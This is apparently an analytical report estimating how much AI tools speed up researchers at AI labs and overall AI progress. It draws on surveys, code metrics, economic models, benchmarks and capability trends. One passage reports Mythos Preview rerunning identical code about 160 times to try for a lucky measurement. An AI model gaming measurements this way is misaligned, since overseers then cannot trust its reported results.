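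METR's survey is a better test of the size, because the same people answered the same question about different dates. Their median estimate of the gain in value was 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, about 1.5 times as high. They had to rely on memory for the first figure, and might underrate older tools that now seem primitive. But the 1.3× estimate is close to the gain of about 32% that METR says developers perceived in its first trial, so memory may not have distorted it much. That trial measured a slowdown, however, so respondents could be accurately remembering a mistaken belief.

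Developers in the first trial took 19% longer with AI, which means they worked at 0.84 times their usual speed. Those who returned for the second trial took 18% less time with AI, which means they worked at 1.22 times their usual speed. The second figure is roughly 1.45 times the first, close to the increase that METR's survey respondents perceived. This is the best available support for a constant bias, but it is weak. Six of the original 16 developers did not return, those who did held back tasks, and the confidence intervals are consistent with anything from almost no change to a doubling. The survey also covered different people and asked about value rather than speed.

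These results make it likely that the gain from AI grew substantially during 2025, and growth of about 1.5 times fits them better than the 2.7 times implied by Anthropic's surveys. Anthropic's staff had access to a stronger model by the spring of 2026, so their gain may really have grown faster, but surveys with different respondents and comparison points cannot establish that. METR recommends that AI companies define the question more carefully, survey enough people, and prioritize managers or productivity researchers over individual staff. It also wants to survey its own respondents again, so that it can compare the gain they report for March 2027 with the 2.5× they predicted.

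## From more code to more research

A company's code records avoid some of the weaknesses of surveys because they do not depend on memory or guesswork. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. It is much less clear how much more research they did as a result.

### The eightfold figure

Anthropic divides the number of lines merged into its codebase by the number of people who have authored code in the past twelve months. Because the result is a mean, a few people who run many agents can raise it a lot, although Anthropic describes it as the output of "the typical engineer". Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. It reached 2.5 times its earlier level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter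 of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It adds that it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad their code.

Another of Anthropic's counts, merged pull requests, rose much less. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for review and merging. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reported that engineers were merging 67% more pull requests per day as they used Claude Code more. By then, lines of code per person had reached 2.5 times the old level. If the two figures have comparable baselines, which they may not, the average pull request had become about 1.5 times as long.

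### Kwa's model

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold figure to estimate serial researcher uplift at Anthropic. He divided a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. He then combined the two with a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of the inputs. The simplest common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

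research = code^β × other work^(1 − β),

where β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and the amount of other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable. Each doubling of code then raises research output by about 41%. An eightfold rise is three doublings, so the uplift is

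8^0.5 = 2.83.

Kwa keeps β at 0.5 for simplicity and says a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift depends heavily on β. It is exactly 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time on code, and 4 if they spent two-thirds.

Cobb-Douglas also assumes a particular answer to how well code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, the two inputs are complements, and more code achieves little unless researchers also do more of everything else. Above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of code can make up for a shortage of other work. A more general function, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), allows any of these values:

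research = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time between code and other work in whatever way produces the most research, both before and after AI. If g is the coding uplift and U the researcher uplift, this gives two equations:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1).

With M at 8 and β at 0.5, choosing a value for σ fixes both g and U.

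| Elasticity σ | Coding uplift g | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code and other work are complements, researchers whose coding speeds up will move their time to the other work. For them to still produce eight times as much code, AI must have made coding enormously faster, which would also have freed a great deal of time. If the two are substitutes, researchers put more hours into code, so a much smaller coding uplift can explain the eightfold rise.

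The offset is this close only because M happens to be about 8. Kwa shows that near σ = 1, raising σ by one unit changes the natural logarithm of U by about

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M].

The term in square brackets is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. When M is 8, the term is 0.08, so U changes by only about 2%. When M was 2.5, in late 2025, the same step would have lowered U by about 12%.

Kwa also uses the table to rule out strong complements. He thinks it is reasonable to believe that coding at Anthropic has sped up less than 23 times and that contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it, which would put σ at 0.5 or above. If extra code were useless without a matching amount of other work (σ = 0), code output could not have more than doubled, no matter how fast coding became.

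So far the model treats all code alike, but AI probably helps more with low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, than with high-stakes code that could ruin an expensive training run. In a second version, Kwa separates the two kinds, treats them as complements, and assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If researchers originally split their coding time evenly between the two, an eightfold rise in lines implies speed-ups of 22.6 times on low-stakes code and 2.8 times on high-stakes code. Many of the new lines are then low-stakes, so the value of the code rises about 6.2 times instead of 8, and the uplift is 2.49. Varying the original low-stakes share from 30% to 90% gives an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66.

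### Ways the estimate could be too high

Under the simple Cobb-Douglas version, uplift would fall to 2 if half of today's lines of code added nothing, and to 1.5 if nearly three-quarters did. Kwa considers several ways that could happen.

AI may write more lines of code to do the same job. Kwa's evidence comes from ten developers in METR's first trial. Their pull requests had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83 that Kwa calls sketchy. Dividing the 8-fold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. The simple model then gives an uplift of 2.1, and the version with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08. With this correction alone, Kwa is no longer confident that uplift exceeds 2.

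Kwa replies that wordiness probably inflates the figure by at most about a factor of two. AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and later models don't seem to him much wordier, so most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 must have another cause. Anthropic's January report supports his premise, since it put the share of code written with Claude Code's help at 70–90%. But a factor of two would bring the simple estimate down to 2. Kwa also concedes that wordiness could get worse as coding speeds up, because researchers would have less time to read what AI writes.

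Readers who replied to Kwa disagreed about how much longer AI-written code is. One guessed that AI uses 25% to 66% more lines for the same function, and perhaps twice as many once surplus tests and instruction files are included. Another thought AI code could be 1.25 to 2.5 times as long, and proposed measuring this by having AI delete every useless line from samples of human and AI code without changing what the code does. Anthropic could run this test on its own codebase.

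The extra code may also be optional work that is hardly worth doing. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming every dependency between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. A larger example comes from Anthropic, where in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were evidently useful, but the time saved overstates the gain, as it does with other optional work.

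Kwa answers that the CES function already allows for some of this, because each additional line is worth less than the one before. He also argues that such code must be worth at least 4% as much as important code that would take equally long to write by hand. Most people at METR are less than 25 times faster on such code with AI, so if it were worth any less, it would not justify the time they spend on it. Even with this minimum, a great deal of the code could be nearly worthless.

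It also depends on people choosing their tasks sensibly, as does the whole model. Kwa accepts that they may not, since directing an AI to write code can be more fun than the rest of the job, and he expects this problem to grow as AI gets better. A reader similarly objected that much of Anthropic's new code goes into products such as Claude Code. Writing it may be an excellent use of time for the company without making research faster. The reader also suspected that engineers have some incentive to produce code because it is easy to count, even if Anthropic does not formally reward it.

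The number of contributors could distort the average too. Suppose 100 engineers each merge 100 lines a day and 100 occasional coders each merge 10, for an average of 55. If the occasional coders stopped and dropped out of the count, the average would rise to 100 without anyone writing more. Kwa thinks such a large change is unlikely. AI has also made coding easier for people in other jobs, and if they joined the count and wrote less than the engineers, they would lower the average.

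Kwa thinks it even less likely that AI has enormously sped up a small amount of trivial code and nothing else. He points out that people now write very little code by hand, so AI must be helping somewhat with non-trivial code too.

The estimate could also be too low. Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If it also sped up other work by 1.3 times, his estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic published the eightfold figure before the quarter ended, and Kwa gets more than tenfold by the end of June when he extends the trend. Overall, he puts the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5, and probably above 2. He considers this consistent with Anthropic's statement that AI has not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress, which depends on computing power as well as staff.

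Kwa was giving his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. His colleague Nate Rush accepted that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of one number. Rush argued that early in such a process "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". He guessed that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that very low-value code might account for another factor of two, which would leave about 2.5 times as much real code. With that figure, the simple model gives an uplift of about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for Mythos Preview. Rush was also more worried than Kwa about who counts as a contributor.

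### What extra code achieved elsewhere

Kwa could not see what Anthropic's extra code accomplished. Two studies of programmers outside the AI labs come closer to measuring this, one at a single company and the other across public software projects.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 of its developers. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests per month as in early 2025.

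To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, using coworkers whose AI use had not changed to remove trends that affected everyone. They found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all the developers at once, and the data cannot show whether AI caused it. Two more cautious statistical methods gave an average effect of only 14% to 18%, although He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

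A public target gives people a reason to inflate the count, but the developers do not seem to have reached it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, although this factor of 1.7 is about what Kwa's wordiness estimate would produce with no change in the work itself. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, which is evidence against the idea that AI was mostly producing optional clean-up, but some of the bug fixes may have repaired code that AI had written. He and colleagues say that their checks do not show the value of the added code.

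The extra code also put pressure on reviewers. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not obviously collapse. But this measure would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

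Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. He and his colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company had many new repositories and did not limit spending on AI tools. Conditions at Anthropic may be at least as favourable, so the bound may not apply there.

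An increase in pull requests may not mean that more software reaches people. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread. Developers who adopted interactive coding agents, such as Claude Code, changed 741% more lines of code, or 8.4 times as many, which is close to Anthropic's figure. But they made only 109% more commits (saved sets of changes), opened 65% more pull requests and published 20% more releases (packaged versions of software that people install).

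Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI tools, including autocomplete and agents that work unsupervised, have together raised commits by 180%, the number of projects developers work on by 50% and releases by 30%. Wordier code can partly explain why lines of code increased more than commits, but not why commits increased more than releases.

Users have shown little interest in the extra software. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But each month's new apps together received roughly the same number of ratings in their first three months as before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat. The new apps may be worse, or people may have trouble finding them among so many.

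Releases and downloads are imperfect measures of research. A release counts once, however many improvements it contains, and a script that answers one question about a training run is useful even if nobody outside the lab sees it. An AI lab does not need customers for its experiments, but it still has to choose them, check them and interpret the results. Those steps can slow research much as review and testing slow releases.

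### Where the time goes

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a CES function much like Kwa's, applied at each stage from lines of code to releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the previous stage's output and the human effort each stage requires. This is well below the range of 0.5 to 2, over which Kwa's answer hardly changes.

With an elasticity of 0.25, Kwa's equations still give an uplift of about 2.5, but only if coding becomes about 270 times faster and researchers spend less than 2% of their time on it, neither of which is believable. If researchers produce eight times as much code but do no more of anything else, their research output rises by only 26% with the same elasticity. The difference between 2.5 and 1.26 comes entirely from the time that faster coding frees for other work.

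The most useful thing Anthropic could disclose about the eightfold figure is therefore how its researchers spend their time, though even that would need interpretation. If they still spend about half their time on code, Kwa would infer that σ is close to 1 and that the extra code is valuable, since otherwise researchers would have moved on to something else. One reader concluded the opposite, that code is a poor substitute for the rest of research and people must be producing too much of it.

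The elasticity of 0.25 is uncertain. Demirer and colleagues derived it from an early autocomplete tool, assumed it was the same at every stage, and describe the result as suggestive. It also measures how code becomes released software, which may differ from how code becomes research. Still, the elasticity suggests that Kwa's figure of 2.5 is in the upper part of a plausible range rather than the middle. Rush's corrections give 1.6, and an uplift between about 1.5 and 2.5 is consistent with most of the evidence.

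The growth of researcher uplift may be easier to estimate than its level. If AI's wordiness has stayed about the same since late 2025, it cancels out when quarters are compared, as a constant survey bias would. In the simple model, the rise from 2.5 to 8 times the old output then implies that uplift grew by a factor of √(8/2.5), or about 1.8, in half a year. The true growth was probably smaller, since the share of optional code has probably risen too.

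## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor. Their experiments take as long to run as before unless the lab adds computing power, and part of each year's progress comes from larger training runs, which depend more on money and chips than on staff. Even if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview were exactly right, it would therefore imply a much smaller speed-up in AI progress, though forecasters disagree about how much smaller.

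### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. If that part used to take a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times as fast. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, of which people work for six and wait for experiments to run for the other four. If AI makes the people four times as fast, their six weeks shrink to one and a half. The project then takes five and a half weeks, a speed-up of 1.8. Doubling the staff's speed again would save less than another week, and even infinitely fast staff would still wait four weeks for the experiments, so the speed-up can never exceed 2.5.

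Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, and staff also came up with more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Claude now reads proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but leaves many for people to catch.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, so it underestimates the speed-up for a lab that can reorganise its work. Researchers can start a second project while the first one's experiments run, or choose their experiments more carefully. But the second project also needs chips, so overlapping projects helps only while the lab has spare ones.

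### Greenblatt's model

Greenblatt's model, from the appendix to his Redwood Research post on Mythos Preview, gives labs some of this flexibility. It combines labour and compute using the Cobb-Douglas function that Kwa used for code and other work:

algorithmic speed-up = U^0.55 × C^0.45,

where U is serial researcher uplift and C is how many times more compute the lab has for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so a lab with staff four times as fast and four times the compute would improve its methods four times as fast. If only the staff speed up, C stays at 1 and the algorithmic speed-up is 4^0.55, or about 2.15.

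Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and one-third to larger training runs, which he assumes continue to grow at their old pace. So

overall speed-up = 2/3 × algorithmic speed-up + 1/3,

which gives about 1.75 for a fourfold uplift. Anthropic treats a doubling of overall progress as the threshold for a dramatic acceleration. To reach it, the lab would have to improve its methods 2.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of about 5.3.

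Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement, and he also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. The table applies all three labour exponents to uplifts of 4, 2.5 (Kwa's estimate) and 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess).

| Labour exponent | Algorithmic speed-up at 4× | Overall speed-up at 4× | Overall speed-up at 2.5× | Overall speed-up at 1.55× | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
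| 0.3 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 21× |
| 0.55 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 1.60 | 1.24 | 3.7× |

A fourfold uplift could thus make overall progress a third faster or more than twice as fast, depending on a number that nobody has measured well. The share of progress that comes from better methods matters less. Increasing that share from 60% to 80% raises the overall speed-up for a fourfold uplift from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

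### Rival estimates

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that coding models were giving perhaps a 15–20% "total factor speed up", up from about 5% six months earlier. He expected the gain to keep growing, and cited Amdahl's law as the reason Anthropic had to keep removing the remaining bottlenecks.

Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives almost the same figure as Amodei, an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.2 at the start of April, even though he thought AI was making engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of research labour, compute is limited, and some progress comes from larger training runs. Amodei did not define his term, so the close match may be partly luck.

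Both men were describing the period before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and their figures are now out of date. By November, METR had concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The baseline is Anthropic a year earlier, when AI was already helping, rather than a lab without AI.

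Estimates of how much uplift a lab would need to double its overall progress differ far more. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card puts it at roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic had observed, which would be about 40x. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x. Anthropic did not publish its formula, but if we keep Greenblatt's two-thirds share, we can work out the exponent each figure implies.

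| Estimate | Uplift needed to double overall progress | Implied labour exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 5.3× | 0.55 |
| AI Futures model | 8× | 0.44 |
| Anthropic | about 40× | 0.25 |

Greenblatt's and the AI Futures Project's exponents are fairly close, giving overall speed-ups of 1.44 and 1.33 for an uplift of 2.5. Anthropic's figure implies that extra labour contributes much less to progress. With an exponent of 0.25, a fourfold uplift would speed up overall progress by only about 27%.

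Greenblatt is very sceptical of Anthropic's figure, since he expects a fortyfold uplift to speed up progress far more than twofold; his formula gives about 5.4. He suggests that the survey may have captured a general impression instead of serial uplift. If the true uplift was 1.55, ten times as much would be 15.5, and the implied exponent would rise to 0.33, which is within the range he finds plausible. Much of the apparent dispute about compute could then really be about how much faster the staff were working. A forecaster should also not combine Anthropic's fourfold uplift with Greenblatt's exponent, because that gives a speed-up of 1.75, which neither of them seems to believe.

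### Whether labour can replace experiments

Under a Cobb-Douglas function, enough labour can always make up for scarce compute, although each further gain takes more labour. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is instead 0.5, with labour's weight still at 0.55, the CES function has the same form as Amdahl's law. A fourfold uplift then speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.15. No amount of labour can speed it up by more than a factor of 2.2, and faster staff alone could never double the pace of overall progress.

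There is little direct evidence about which case is closer to the truth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of how labs responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but its findings were inconclusive. The paper also cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%. A lab would use that much of its compute for experiments if nothing could replace them, but it might also do so because they were good value.

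Anthropic argues that the limit is tight because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale before relying on them. In April 2026, for example, it had Claude agents study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Although AI can run many small experiments cheaply, a lab may still need large ones to find out which results hold at scale.

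However, Lifland expects labs with vast amounts of AI labour to shift towards research that needs less compute. AI can also reduce the compute that experiments need by speeding up their code. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to optimise a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

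Anthropic warns against treating these as real training speed-ups, because they depend on how inefficient the original program was. Cunningham and colleagues similarly point out that if a lab's code already gets half the performance its chips can deliver, perfect code could at most double its speed. They expect AI to produce spurts of progress in areas like code efficiency, which end when the easy gains run out or another part of the system becomes the limit.

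More chips would also ease the limit, and the total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold each year. But the historical trend already includes that growth, so counting it as an effect of AI assistance would exaggerate the speed-up. Compute would add to the acceleration only if labs bought it faster than before, for example with revenue from better models.

Two of the economics paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's later assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up. This makes a hard ceiling close to today's pace less likely, but it is weaker evidence about an uplift of 20 or 40, which is far outside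 anything a lab has experienced.

### Choosing better experiments

A lab can also learn more from the same chips by choosing better experiments. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure this skill, known as research taste, in language models, argues that it multiplies the efficiency of compute. In Greenblatt's formula, learning twice as much from each experiment would have the same effect as doubling compute, and would make algorithmic progress 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Poor taste wastes compute. In one session Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try for a lucky measurement.

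*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured part of this skill directly. The researchers gave models eight unpublished research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent did the programming in every run. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single chip. The researchers also recruited 24 experts, who had the same coding agent and budget. The best human attempt on each problem was the baseline.

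The main measure is the compute the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5's ratio was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically matched the expert with less than half the compute. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The best models' compute efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

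The quality of the models' final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no such acceleration. These findings are compatible if progress on a problem slows towards the end of a run. A model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert might then pass the expert's final score many hours before the run ends, so a small gain in quality appears as a large reduction in the compute needed. The three-month doubling time may therefore overstate how quickly AI is becoming able to find things that experts would miss.

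The test conditions also favour AI. Every problem came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the compute efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. The models also had weaker research habits than the best experts. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

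None of the 540 model submissions examined contained a component absent from the existing literature, and neither did the experts' submissions. On problems like these, skilfully tuning and combining known methods was enough for both the models and the experts.

TasteVal also offers some evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became about 1.38 times as efficient with compute, at 53% higher cost. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. They also asked models to predict an experiment's score from its description and the results so far, since a researcher who can predict a result does not need to run the experiment. Models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best achievable accuracy. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it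 around October 2030, which is much slower than the improvement in their efficiency on the main test.

TasteVal does not test the choice of research problem, and other evidence on research judgement is mixed. Anthropic selected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude Code in early 2026, all because the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

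Because of this selection, 64% is a poor measure of whether the model has better judgement than the staff. On a control set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates applied to one model across a whole project, the researcher would have to go wrong about two-thirds of the time for the model to do better at half the moments. The control result is also some evidence that the judge did not simply prefer Claude's ideas. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models faced the same cases. A model that often suggests a better step when a researcher has gone wrong could save a lot of compute, provided that the researcher can tell when to follow its suggestions.

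Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. But they found that it misjudged the quality of its ideas, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. People also find it hard to judge research ideas before anyone has tried them. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time on TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Tests that rely on expert opinion may fail to identify a model that judges ideas better than the experts do.

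### When ideas get harder to find

Greenblatt's formula gives the speed-up at a particular moment, before diminishing returns set in. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain in efficiency takes more work. A lab that permanently doubled its research effort would therefore speed up sharply and then slow down again.

Suppose a lab's methods double in efficiency each time its cumulative research effort doubles, and that this total has been doubling every year. AI then permanently doubles the amount of research the lab does relative to what it would have done without AI. Progress is twice as fast at first, but the speed-up fades. Efficiency doubles 1.58 times in the first year instead of once, then 1.22 times in the second year and 1.10 times in the third. In the end the lab is one year ahead of its old path and progressing at its old pace. A forecaster who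 assumed that progress would stay twice as fast would expect the lab to gain another year on its old path every year.

An earlier model from the AI Futures Project made this mistake by implicitly assuming that if AI doubled the pace of software research forever, software efficiency would also grow twice as fast forever. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* corrected the error and lowered the estimates of how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. Together, these changes moved the forecast date for full coding automation about two years later. Adding compute for experiments, which the earlier model had left out, delayed it by about another year.

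For progress to keep accelerating without extra staff or chips, uplift has to grow faster than research gets harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses this as a rate of return. If each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the supply of automated research labour, the next doubling takes less time. In this analysis, making models more capable is not enough. Labs also have to reduce the compute needed to run them, so that the same chips can support more AI researchers.

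Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration in AI progress to sustain itself. Using the uplift that AI engineers reported, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. The true gain would be lower if those reports were exaggerated. METR's note calls the calibration a loose first draft and identifies the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part.

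That calculation leaves out improvements in research taste, which could make the loop stronger. In the AI Futures model, better taste alone can sometimes sustain an acceleration after AI fully automates research. This happened in 38% of simulations in December 2025, and in 51% with the parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's developers, used in August 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn found that substituting TasteVal's rate of improvement raised the figure to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend will continue and that skills they did not test, such as choosing problems, will improve just as quickly.

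They also added taste to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, and found that the loop would probably sustain itself in a lab where AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the research budget still paid for human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only under the more optimistic assumptions about returns to research, and only if experiments took no more than about 30% of spending.

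## Whether capability trends have accelerated, and why

If AI is making labs faster, the models they release should be improving faster too. Public measures do show an acceleration, but it began in 2024, when AI could do little to help researchers. The evidence for a second acceleration varies by measure and lab.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI tested whether the record score on its Capabilities Index began rising at a different rate between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted one straight line to the 17 record scores, then two lines joined at a date, trying 5,000 dates for the join. The two lines fitted best when joined at 8 April 2024. Up to that date, the record rose by 8.3 points per year. It then rose by 15.5 points per year, 1.85 times as fast.

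Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, so Epoch AI penalised the two-line model for its extra parameters. The two-line model still did better, by a factor of 5.7 on the stricter of its two tests. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% in October 2024.

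A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight curves on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and a set of machine learning problems called WeirdML. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted new results, rather than how well it fit past ones. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the errors over the following six months, then added the next AI model and repeated the process.

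Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, described all three best. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. Labs train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Reasoning models' scores started higher and rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several other accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

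WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs have not focused their recent training on conditions like these. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to reveal a modest acceleration. The measures that did show acceleration mainly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less.

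Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was 4.7 points above the line for other models. That jump may explain why the first analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was available. The analysis fitted two joined lines, which cannot show a sudden jump, so the best fit has to start rising faster before the jump happens.

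The record score on the index has followed a straight line since 2024. The last record in the data was set in June 2026, and the line reaches 166 points in late September if extended past that date. GPT-6 Astra, which led the index in the autumn, scored 166. The best public models have therefore kept improving at the faster pace that began in 2024, with no sign of further acceleration.

### How fast time horizons double

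METR's doubling time for time horizons has fallen from seven months over the long run to four months more recently, a speed-up of about 1.75 times. Individual models show a similar speed-up. By METR's estimates, horizons grew from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a doubling every eight and a half months. From OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, they grew from 39 minutes to 4.8 hours, a doubling every 3.9 months.

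Fithian found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, which makes this contrast more striking. The first period falls entirely inside that range, so its doublings should have been easier than the later ones, yet they took more than twice as long. However, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is very uncertain. If the true value were 1.8 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, the second period's doubling time would be almost eight months, and most of the acceleration would disappear.

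These intervals have widened because few of METR's original tasks were long enough to be hard for the best models. METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if the model fails at a fair number of tasks. The top of the interval was 3.5 times the bottom for o1-preview in September 2024, 11 times for Claude Opus 4.5 and more than 12 times for Claude Opus 4.6.

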